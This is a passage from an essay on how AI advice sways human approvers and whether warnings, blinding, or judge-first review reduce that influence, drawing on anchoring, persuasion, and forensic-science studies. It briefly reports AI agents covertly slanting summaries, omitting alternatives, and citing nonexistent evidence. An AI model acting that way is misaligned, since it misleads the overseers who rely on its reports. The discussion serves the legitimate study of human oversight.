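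The open conversation shows that people can recognise persuasion and still be persuaded. Participants rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. Their opinions still moved substantially. This comparison can't show whether they would have moved even further if they hadn't recognised what the chatbot was doing.

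### From a single exposure to repeated approval

A notice might be more or less useful to a manager who approves an agent's work every day than to the people in these experiments. The readers of policy messages saw one message, and the people with disputes had one conversation about their own behaviour. The teachers had relevant expertise, but they marked a single exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, and no student's grade depended on the result. A manager who has to answer for a bad decision might take a warning more seriously, but might also stop reading it after the first week. None of the experiments with notices tested whether people still pay attention to one on the hundredth case.

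Experience with an AI doesn't necessarily make people resist it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. Each time, they then saw a second opinion, which they knew came from an algorithm. They didn't know the algorithm was biased. They switched their answer in 32.72% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with it also made their own judgments more biased.

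The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is more encouraging. Its weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden argument's effect grew over time. Without any notice, participants who had the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than others rated the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it. But approvers, unlike private users, usually have to keep using the chatbot their employer bought.

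An approver also normally knows that the work came from an AI, so a source label adds even less than it did for the readers of policy messages. But unlike those readers, the approver has a file to check the advice against. A notice might still be useful if it made the manager open the placement records, even if the summary seemed just as convincing. This benefit can't be assumed, because in the teachers' experiment the correct answers were on the same page as the wrong mark and many teachers still didn't use them fully.

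## Why knowing about an influence does not remove it, and what a notice can add

Many of the Greek teachers who saw an unfairly harsh mark raised it, but not by enough. Noticing a problem and wanting to fix it may not be enough to undo its influence. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions for correcting a bias that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described in 1994: people must know that the bias has affected them, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

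A notice that the AI "may be biased" might help the manager of the job-training programme to see a slant, and perhaps to care about it. But it doesn't give the direction or size of the bias, or any extra time before the deadline, so its effect is hard to predict. The Bet On It blog post *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments that drew people's attention to a possible bias. Awareness removed the bias in some experiments, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

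### Warnings about anchoring

Wilson and his co-authors tested several warnings on 408 students by asking them how many doctors the local phone book listed, a question they knew little about. Most of the students first copied down an "ID number" and judged whether the number of doctors was higher or lower than that number. Students who received no number guessed 219 on average. Every group that received one guessed significantly more, regardless of which warning it read or when.

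The warnings did have some effect. Students correctly warned beforehand that large numbers push estimates up gave average answers between 487 and 539, still more than twice 219. Those told the opposite averaged 641. People seem to have adjusted in whichever direction the warning indicated, so a notice that gets the direction wrong could make matters worse. Another group, who read the warning after answering and could then revise, lowered their average answer of 745 significantly, though still not enough.

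Wilson and his co-authors think that the students didn't know how much to adjust. This is plausible, but none of the warnings said how large the anchor's effect would be, so the experiment can't show whether that would have helped. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, motivation alone, in the form of a chance to win dinner for two, didn't reduce the effect.

A 2005 experiment with 48 people at a Boston railway station found that a warning helped people move away from anchors they had thought of themselves, but not from anchors the researchers gave them. Smith and Norris repeated the experiment with about twelve times as many people and found no overall effect on either kind of anchor (*Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, 2019). In three replications with 657 people, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues also found no evidence that warnings help (*Need for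 Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, 2024).

Warnings may work better against arguments, because people can argue back. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that persuasion researchers usually avoid warning participants, partly because they expect a warning to produce resistance. The political warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did produce some resistance. Flattery seems harder to resist. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. Some of them knew the praise was unrelated to their play, but they still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did.

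Correcting for an AI's recommendation is harder than correcting for an ID number. The students should have ignored the number completely, but the manager usually has good reason to give the agent's forecast some weight, and so has to remove the slant while keeping the information.

### Bias in other people

A warning also has little effect on people who think it applies to someone else. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with their fellow students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them (87%) rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and the researchers asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 thought it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63% stood by their rating and 13% thought they had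 been too modest. Some of the 79 were surely better than average, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated parts of this research with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again rated themselves less prone to bias than others, by about one standard deviation. Earlier research they cite found that doctors thought gifts from drug companies did not influence them but strongly influenced their peers.

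One explanation is that people judge others by their actions but themselves by introspection, which rarely reveals a bias. Pronin and colleagues found no gap between how people rated themselves and others on failings they can observe in themselves, such as procrastination. Chandrashekar and colleagues did find one, but it was much smaller than the gap for biases.

The students in the phone-book experiment reacted this way. The warnings convinced them that anchors affect people in general, but they rated their own susceptibility close to "no effect". Those who denied being influenced at all still guessed 365 doctors on average, well above 219. A manager who reads that "users tend to follow this agent too readily" may likewise agree but assume it applies to other people.

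### How much to take off

Suppose the manager does accept that the slant is personal and wants to remove it. In the forecasting example, the manager started at 40%, the agent's estimate was 60%, and a weight of 0.5 gave a final answer of 50%. If a slant had added 15 points to the agent's estimate, honest advice would have been 45% and the manager would have answered

40 + 0.5 × (45 − 40) = 42.5.

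The right correction to the final answer is therefore

weight × slant = 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points.

| What the manager does after arriving at 50% | Final forecast | Compared with 42.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the notice | 50% | 7.5 points too high |
| Takes off 2 points | 48% | 5.5 points too high |
| Takes off 7.5 points | 42.5% | Correct |
| Takes off the whole 15 points | 35% | 7.5 points too low |

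Subtracting the whole 15-point slant is no better than ignoring the notice, because only half of the slant had reached the manager's answer. If the manager gives the advice less weight, subtracting the whole slant is worse than ignoring the notice. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.37 for neutrally described advisers. At that weight, the slant adds about 5.6 points to the answer, so subtracting 15 leaves it about 9.4 points too low.

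People do overcorrect in practice. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) studied priming, in which a recently encountered idea influences a person's next judgment. According to Wilson and his co-authors, participants who were reminded of the earlier task adjusted their impression of a person too far in the other direction. Wilson and his co-authors suggest that people correct according to their own theories of what influences them, so they overcorrect for a word like "kind", which they expect to affect them, and barely correct for an irrelevant number, which they do not.

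A notice that the AI "may be biased" gives neither the slant of the advice nor the weight the manager put on it. A notice that "this agent overstates unemployment by about 15 points" would give only the slant. A manager who read the summary before forming a view doesn't know the weight. If the AI's figure was 60% and the manager ended up at 50%, they might have started at 40% and given the advice a weight of 0.5, or started at 20% and given it a weight of 0.75. The right correction is 7.5 points in the first case and 11.25 points in the second.

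The manager could avoid this problem by correcting the advice itself, subtracting 15 from 60 before giving it any weight. That requires reading the notice first and having attention to spare. Gilbert and Osborne, in *Thinking Backward*, found that mentally busy people often failed to correct their first impressions of others and could only sometimes do so afterwards. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10.

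If the agency knows the size of the slant well enough to print it, though, it can usually subtract the slant before the manager sees the figure. That leaves notices mainly for slants that nobody has measured, whose size a notice can't give.

### Framing and missing evidence

The forecast at least gives the manager a number to adjust. But if the summary opens with "six in ten trainees were still unemployed", the manager may form a first opinion of the programme while reading it, and so have no earlier, unaided opinion to go back to. The manager can reword this as "four in ten found work", but would still not know what a reader who had never seen the gloomier version would have concluded.

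Framing can also affect which questions the manager asks. Requarth points out that a person can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about different questions. If the agent presents the programme in terms of cost per job, the manager might dispute its figures and recommendation but never ask whether the trainees who found jobs kept them. Spotting a wrong figure takes expertise in the subject, but Requarth argues that noticing a change in one's own sense of the problem is a separate skill, which experts don't necessarily have.

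Missing evidence is even harder to allow for, because nobody can estimate the effect of evidence without some idea of what it is. Suppose a notice says that the summary "may omit relevant documents". The manager already knows that the summary mentions only nine of the four hundred documents, but not what the other 391 contain. Leaning towards keeping the programme would be the right correction if the agent had left out trainees' praise for the evening classes, but the wrong one if it had left out complaints about the teaching.

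A summary can even hide that there is something to disagree about. Wang and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries led people to see polarised online discussions as balanced. A manager who reads that "feedback was mixed" has little reason to suspect that the evening students loved the programme and the daytime students walked out.

### Direction and error rates

The best evidence for a more specific notice concerns direction. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, gave 249 students ten general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, each with a high or a low anchor. Half the students learned which side of the anchor the answer was on. The researchers measured anchoring as

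(average estimate with high anchor − average estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor),

so that 0 means no anchoring and 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchors did. It was 0.51 when students didn't know the direction and 0.32 when they did. The chance to win $100 for accuracy reduced anchoring only among those who knew the direction.

In a related experiment, Simmons and his co-authors found a reason why effort alone might not help. Students estimated the distance between Detroit and Phoenix after seeing an anchor of 1,200 miles. Only 27% thought they had moved too little from the anchor when they didn't know whether the answer was above or below it, compared with 51% when they did. People who are unsure of the direction often fear they have already gone too far.

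However, these students learned something about the answer itself, that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles. A notice that an agent tends to overstate unemployment is true only on average and may be wrong about the file a manager is reviewing. A directional notice about an AI therefore probably helps less, as the political warnings suggest, since they removed only about a quarter of the chatbot's influence.

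An error rate can help the manager decide how much to check, provided that it comes from similar cases. Suppose the agent is wrong about 5% of large programmes and 50% of small ones, and two-thirds of its cases are large. Its overall error rate is

(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 20%.

A manager with a small programme who reads "wrong in one case out of five" will check far too little. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, and showing the model's confidence in each estimate helped people trust it more appropriately. Those results don't establish that people's decisions improved.

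Where no answer is clearly right, an agency can't report an error rate, but it can still measure whether the agent favors one outcome. It could give the agent a set of evenly balanced files and print the result: "On files where our reviewers were evenly split, this agent recommended closure 80% of the time." The manager can then see that a recommendation to close is weak evidence for closing.

### The options and evidence left out

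A notice could also name the defensible choices that the agent rejected. The agent in the Anthropic trial rarely made the case for them. If it had reported a gain of 5% per hectare but 2% relative to operating cost, to use the earlier invented figures, the analyst would have seen that the recommendation depended on the measure. A notice could also show the manager of the job-training programme the placement rates after three months and after twelve.

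This is more promising than a warning because the manager doesn't have to estimate how large an influence was, but that is an inference the trial did not test. The agent might write a weak case for an alternative or leave out the one that matters, so someone else should check the list or a separate process should generate it.

Links to the missing documents are less likely to be enough. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary click on fewer of the links that follow. They also found that customer reviews could displace a first impression from a summary, but participants saw those reviews on the screen without having to look for them. Printing a few documents that contradict the recommendation beside it would probably help approvers more than giving them access to all four hundred.

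### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes when they can see what it based its answer on. In the study, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

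Such explanations may not add much to accurate advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant.

A highlighted area shows which part of an X-ray the model relied on, but the model can use the right part and still misread it. Today's systems can also give their reasons in words and answer questions. This doesn't clearly make them safer, because they can argue fluently for a wrong answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reviews research which found that a conversation can help people rely on an AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also make them rely on it too much when it is wrong.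 Wang and colleagues mention a more encouraging result in diabetes prediction, where explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, though the reflection may have mattered as much as the explanations.

### Training approvers

An organisation could teach approvers about AI in general instead of adding a notice to each case. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied doctors with such training in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were sound in every case for half the doctors but contained deliberate errors in three cases for the rest.

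Doctors offered some flawed AI advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those offered only sound advice. The advice differed on only three cases, so the gap on those cases would be about 23 points if the groups did equally well on the rest. The gap might have been larger if every doctor had consulted the AI, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% did.

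Training therefore didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, if at all. The gap between the two groups also doesn't measure how much harm the errors did, because good advice helped the better group on the same three cases. Jabbour and colleagues could measure the harm because they knew how accurate their clinicians were without AI.

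Training should help most with errors that an approver can check. In one of the trial's cases, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis with a nerve and muscle test that wasn't in the file, which a doctor could discover by looking for the test. A course can teach that habit, but it can't give the manager a similar way to check a preference for one sound measure over another. Training may also make people overconfident. Requarth describes a study in which people answered law-school admission questions with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

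### Reasons to disclose anyway

Even if disclosure does not improve the approver's judgment, it supports accountability by recording who supplied the advice and what interest they had in it. If the job-training programme closes and its replacement turns out to belong to the agent's vendor, the trainees and the agency's board can ask why the agency accepted that arrangement. Without a record, they may never learn of the vendor's interest.

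Disclosure also makes later audits possible. Suppose the agency discovers next year that one version of the agent regularly left out interviews with evening students. If every file records the agent's version, its instructions, the documents it read and what the manager saw, the agency can find the affected decisions and reopen them. An auditor can also compare hundreds of decisions and find patterns that no single manager could have noticed. A line reading "AI-assisted" would help little with this. The full record would be too long for an approval screen, but it can be kept in the file.

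Approvers also have a claim to know what they are signing. The manager is responsible for the decision, and might reasonably want a second summary, or refuse to sign, after learning that the first came from a vendor with a stake in the outcome. *Annie, Are You Okay?* argues for making an AI's goals and its use of personal information visible, and for giving people control over personalisation, even though its participants recognised the tailoring and still followed the advice. People can be entitled to information that doesn't change what they do. Many patients would want to know whether a manufacturer had paid their surgeon, even if they went ahead with the operation.

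These reasons don't justify holding approvers responsible for a bias they had no way to correct. An agency that answers a complaint with "the manager was warned" is using the notice to shift blame to the manager, even though the agency chose the agent, wrote the notice and could measure the bias better than the manager could.

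## Withholding the AI's recommendation or its source

If a notice can't remove an influence, an agency can try to keep the influence from reaching the manager. Researchers call this blinding, which means withholding information because it could bias a judgment. An approval screen could hide the AI's recommendation, the fact that an AI produced it, or case details that shouldn't affect the decision.

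| What the agency hides | Bias this removes | Information this costs |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation ("discontinue") | Anchoring on the agent's answer, and a lower demand for evidence | The agent's judgment, which may be better than the manager's |
| The source ("an AI wrote this") | Extra deference or suspicion towards AI work | A hint about which mistakes to look for |
| Irrelevant details (the programme director's divorce) | Sympathy, dislike and expectations that have nothing to do with results | Nothing, if everyone agrees that the detail is irrelevant |

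### Blinding in forensic science

Forensic scientists have worked out blinding in the most detail, partly because of an experiment reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006). Five fingerprint examiners, with 17 years' experience on average, each received a pair of prints from a colleague, who said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier.

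The examiners were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three now called the pair a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the match. Five people is a very small sample, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without a story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes another experiment with a smaller effect, in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

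Context can also make experts more cautious. In *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), context made fingerprint specialists more reluctant to declare a match. This is still a bias, though less likely to get an innocent person convicted.

Some biasing information is irrelevant to the examiner's task, such as a suspect's criminal record. A laboratory can deal with this by having a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what the examiner needs. But the examiner does need the suspect's fingerprint, and someone who has just studied it may start to see its features in a smudge from the crime scene. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure for this problem called linear sequential unmasking:

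1. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene on its own and documents what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the original analysis, but only within limits, and must document every change.

An earlier version of the method allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also let examiners revise judgments they recorded as tentative fairly easily, but require a blind review by a colleague to revise confident ones. If much of the first analysis is tentative, several examiners can analyse the print separately and reach a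 consensus before any of them sees the suspect's print.

A later version extends the method to other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. The manager of the job-training programme might therefore read the placement records before the director's explanation of them. Asking approvers to record a verdict before they see the AI's answer applies the same idea to advice.

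Computer rankings can also bias examiners. When police search a fingerprint database, the software lists possible matches in order of similarity. Stewart and Kukucka describe research in which examiners received these lists in shuffled order. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a face from a surveillance camera with three candidates, each randomly assigned a "confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the perpetrator than the one with the lowest (4.21 versus 3.20 on a seven-point scale). But those who picked a culprit chose the three about equally often, so the scores had no detectable effect on the decision. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding such scores and shuffling the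 candidates. This would also discard whatever the software got right, which is a bigger loss when the software is more accurate.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent objection to blinding, that context makes experts more accurate. On this view, a detective's hunch about a suspect is often right, so an examiner who leans towards it may be right more often too. The article cites Bill Thompson's statistical model in reply. In the model, irrelevant information lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match, and even a small drop can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

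Context can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) gives the example of a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. If this sways the analyst, the jury hears the eyewitness once in person and again through the DNA result. An approver could make a similar mistake if the agent recommends closing the programme partly because of a critical newspaper article. A manager who has also read the article would count it twice by treating the recommendation as a separate reason to close.

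### Experts who do not know who hired them

Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses, because in American civil cases each side usually chooses and pays its own. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the risk posed by the same offenders. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores.

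In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposes hiding the client's identity from the expert. A litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary selects a qualified expert, pays them and sends them the case without saying which side asked. The expert therefore can't favour the client. Others had proposed that courts appoint the experts, but Robertson notes that this raised concerns about accuracy and was never widely adopted in America.

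Blinding seems to make experts more persuasive. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. They randomly varied which expert, if either, was blind to the client. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that in earlier research of this kind, jurors found a blinded expert more credible and voted more often for the side that used one.

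This doesn't show that the verdicts were more accurate. Telling jurors that an expert was blinded is itself a disclosure, and they responded by trusting the expert more. That trust could be misplaced if, for instance, a litigant commissioned opinions from several blinded experts and presented only the most favourable.

An agency can apply the same idea to an AI by keeping the department's preferred outcome out of the agent's instructions. This takes almost no effort and removes one possible source of slant in the summary. But it doesn't remove a lean that is present without any instructions, as there was in the Anthropic trial. Telling approvers that the agent wasn't given the department's preference might therefore lead them to trust its summary too much. Someone could also run the agent ten times and keep the summary they liked best, which is much cheaper than hiring ten experts.

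### Hiding the recommendation

Hiding the AI's answer from approvers prevents them from anchoring on it. Anchoring can be strong even among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure. Approvers who see no recommendation still need information to base a decision on, so designers have tried interfaces that give evidence for and against each option without choosing one.

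*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared interfaces that make a recommendation with one that withholds it. Its 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

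The study calculated people's ability to tell cases apart and their threshold for saying yes from the hit rate H, the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of absent themes that the person accepts by mistake:

ability to tell cases apart: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold for saying yes: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means a person tells the two kinds of case apart better, and a higher c means they require more evidence before saying yes.

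The invented figures below show how managers' threshold for closing a programme can shift without changing their accuracy. The managers review 100 failing programmes and 100 sound ones, and "yes" means closing the programme.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Failing programmes closed | 70 | 80 |
| Sound programmes closed | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 150 | 150 |
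| Ability to tell cases apart (d′) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Threshold for closing (c) | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The managers are right 75% of the time in both columns, but with a recommendation they close ten more sound programmes.

The experiment had a similar result. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but every group that saw a recommendation had a lower threshold than the group without AI. It was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with an explanation. The group that saw only evidence had a threshold 0.09 lower, which could be chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their knowledge didn't predict their threshold. None of the participants were professionals, so the results are weak evidence about trained approvers.

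The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than it looks. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could be chance, and the contrast is clear only with the group that saw both a recommendation and an explanation. A lower threshold is also not always worse. The participants without AI were very cautious about saying yes, and the right amount of caution depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The worry is that an interface can change the threshold without anyone deciding to change it. People also took longer with evidence alone, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 with only a recommendation.

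Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found a clearer benefit. They asked 302 people to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high, with help from an AI that was wrong on half the questions.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence for the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
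| The evidence for and against all three prices, with the answer hidden | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices also judged their chances of being right slightly better, and took no longer. But an agency would hardly use an AI that was wrong half the time, and hiding the answer is less useful when the AI is usually right. In this experiment, hiding it and showing all the evidence prevented about 20.6 agreements per 100 wrong answers and lost about 6.6 per 100 right ones. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the gains and losses balance when

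20.6 × (1 − p) = 6.6 × p, so p = 0.76.

If the AI had been right more than 76% of the time, hiding its answer would have led to fewer correct decisions overall. This threshold assumes that everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong answer then found the right one. If only half did, the threshold would fall to 61%. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a more accurate AI.

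Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from withholding the recommendation. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated whether four strangers earned more than the median income. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly whether they saw a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or no AI output. When people had to click to see the evidence, only 63% opened it for all four strangers. Every group with AI mentioned fewer of the strangers' characteristics when explaining their estimates than the group without it. Removing the recommendation evidently didn't get people to study the case as closely as those working alone.

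An AI's recommendation can help people correct their mistakes, and hiding it removes that help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had answered a question wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 64% of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the US law-school admission test got 72.5% right when they saw the AI's answer with its explanation, and 48.5% when they saw only the answer. The AI alone got 60%. The explanations also helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes.

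However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. One plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. That would be a reason to show the manager the agent's reasoning about the placement figures, which the manager can check, but to withhold its view on whether the programme is worth the money.

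An agency could also withhold the recommendation only in some cases. Kornowicz cites research in which people who saw an AI's recommendations only where it was more likely than they were to be right relied on it less when it was wrong. To do this, the agency has to know where the agent does better than its managers, which it can't establish for decisions with no right answer.

### Hiding only the source

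An agency could show the recommendation without saying that an AI made it. This would remove the effect of the label, such as the Greek teachers' greater deference to a harsh mark from an "AI" grader. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose among research summaries written by people, by an AI, or by people and then edited by an AI. 55% chose the edited version when they knew which was which. When they didn't know, no version was significantly more popular, and they couldn't reliably tell them apart.

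Hiding the source of a recommendation would probably help little in most approvals, because source labels barely changed how much policy messages persuaded people. Approvers would still see the recommendation, which can anchor their judgment whoever wrote it.

Hiding whether an AI or a colleague wrote a summary also makes it harder for a manager to know what to check, because the two are likely to make different mistakes. An AI might cite an interview that doesn't exist, as the chatbot in the Pakistani trial cited a test that wasn't in the patient's file. A colleague who cites an interview has usually read it, but might be tired by the fortieth file or protective of a friend's programme.

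Withholding this information also conflicts with the agency's duty to be candid with the people who sign its decisions and have to answer for them. Overseers can't stay alert to automation bias, as the EU's AI Act expects them to, if they don't know that an AI is involved.

A partial compromise could follow the fingerprint experiment, in which examiners had agreed in advance to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without knowing when. Managers could agree to receive some summaries from colleagues and some from an AI, and learn each one's source after deciding. This would be honest about the arrangement, and it suits a trial of how labels affect managers. As a permanent practice, it would still leave them without the source as a clue while they were deciding.

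### When the AI chose the evidence

Hiding the word "discontinue" does little if the agent also chose the nine documents that the manager reads. The manager may simply infer the recommendation from them. In the house-price experiment, the AI gave each feature of a house, such as its age, a weight for each price:

weight = log [ P(feature if the price is right) ÷ P(feature if another price is right) ].

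The hidden answer was essentially the price with the highest total, so people could often work it out by comparing the evidence. For one house whose correct price was high, the evidence pointed strongly to medium, and Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium.

Supporting evidence can make a wrong recommendation harder to resist. In the experiment with physicians, those who were right at first resisted the AI's wrong answers 92% of the time when the AI gave no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it gave one. Citations also raised physicians' acceptance of correct answers from 34% to 77%.

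*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that a summary can also reframe what the documents say. To protect the manager from the agent's selection and framing, the agency has to provide material that the agent didn't shape. The most direct way is to give the manager the raw records, but few managers will read four hundred documents. The agency could provide a sample instead, but it should be random, because letting the agent pick it would bring back the original problem. A random sample will probably reveal a common theme that the agent left out, but it will probably miss a rare and important document. If 40 of the 400 documents praise the evening classes, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 5% chance of including the only letter alleging fraud.

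The order in which approvers read the material matters too. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check an AI's long answers by researching online themselves. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong, perhaps because they had started from the AI's version and looked for support. The manager should probably read the sample before the summary, because Wang and colleagues found that whatever people read first anchors their judgment. Neither experiment tested random samples with approvers.

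A second summary could cover more of the file than a sample. Whoever prepares it needs to work from the original documents without seeing the first summary, as in blind verification at forensic laboratories. Dror describes a 2024 case in which an Oregon court excluded a second firearms examiner's confirmation because that examiner already knew the first's conclusion. A person or a different model is a better choice than a second run of the same model, though two models may share some tendencies. The manager can then check the documents wherever the summaries differ. This is a sensible precaution, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

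Researchers have tested something close to presenting the strongest case for each option, with mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after two AIs argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one AI argued one side. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI that was right 75% of the time. Reading the AI's arguments for both answers first made people more accurate on questions it got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

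The quality of the single adviser may explain the difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that in many debate experiments, the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so people who defer to it do badly. Deferring to an AI that is right 75% of the time works much better and is harder to beat. Showing managers the strongest case for each option therefore seems most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when no answer is clearly right and the manager mainly needs to know that there is a choice.

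The method still needs a human reader. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges were no more accurate after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Debate made judges more accurate if they had started with a correct belief and less accurate if they had started with a mistaken one.

Presenting both sides can also make a weak option seem stronger than it is. If 95% of the evidence favours keeping the programme, two equally long and well-written cases will misrepresent that evidence. Each case should therefore include the share of the evidence in the file that supports it, and someone other than the agent should check that figure. The agency should also vary which case comes first, since order can affect the choice in ways that are hard to predict. In *LLM or Human?*, readers were less likely to choose the summary they saw first.

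## Having the approver judge before seeing the AI's answer

If an agency never shows managers the AI's recommendation, it loses whatever the AI got right. It can instead hide the recommendation only until the manager has recorded a verdict, a procedure known as judge-first review. For the job-training programme, it would have four steps:

1. The manager reads the case, including original records that the agent did not select or summarise.
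2. The manager records a verdict (continue, discontinue or undecided), the main reasons for it and a confidence rating. The system locks the entry.
3. The system shows the agent's recommendation and reasons.
4. The manager keeps or changes the verdict and explains why.

The manager then has a position to compare with the agent's, and the agency has a record of what the manager thought without the agent's input. The manager may still switch sides, as analysts in the Anthropic trial often did when the agent argued against them, but the record is useful either way.

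### Cognitive forcing

Researchers call judge-first review a form of cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and other measures that interrupt a quick judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the term into research on AI advice. A few earlier studies had asked people to decide before seeing an algorithm's answer, but the 2021 study tested this as one of several remedies for over-reliance.

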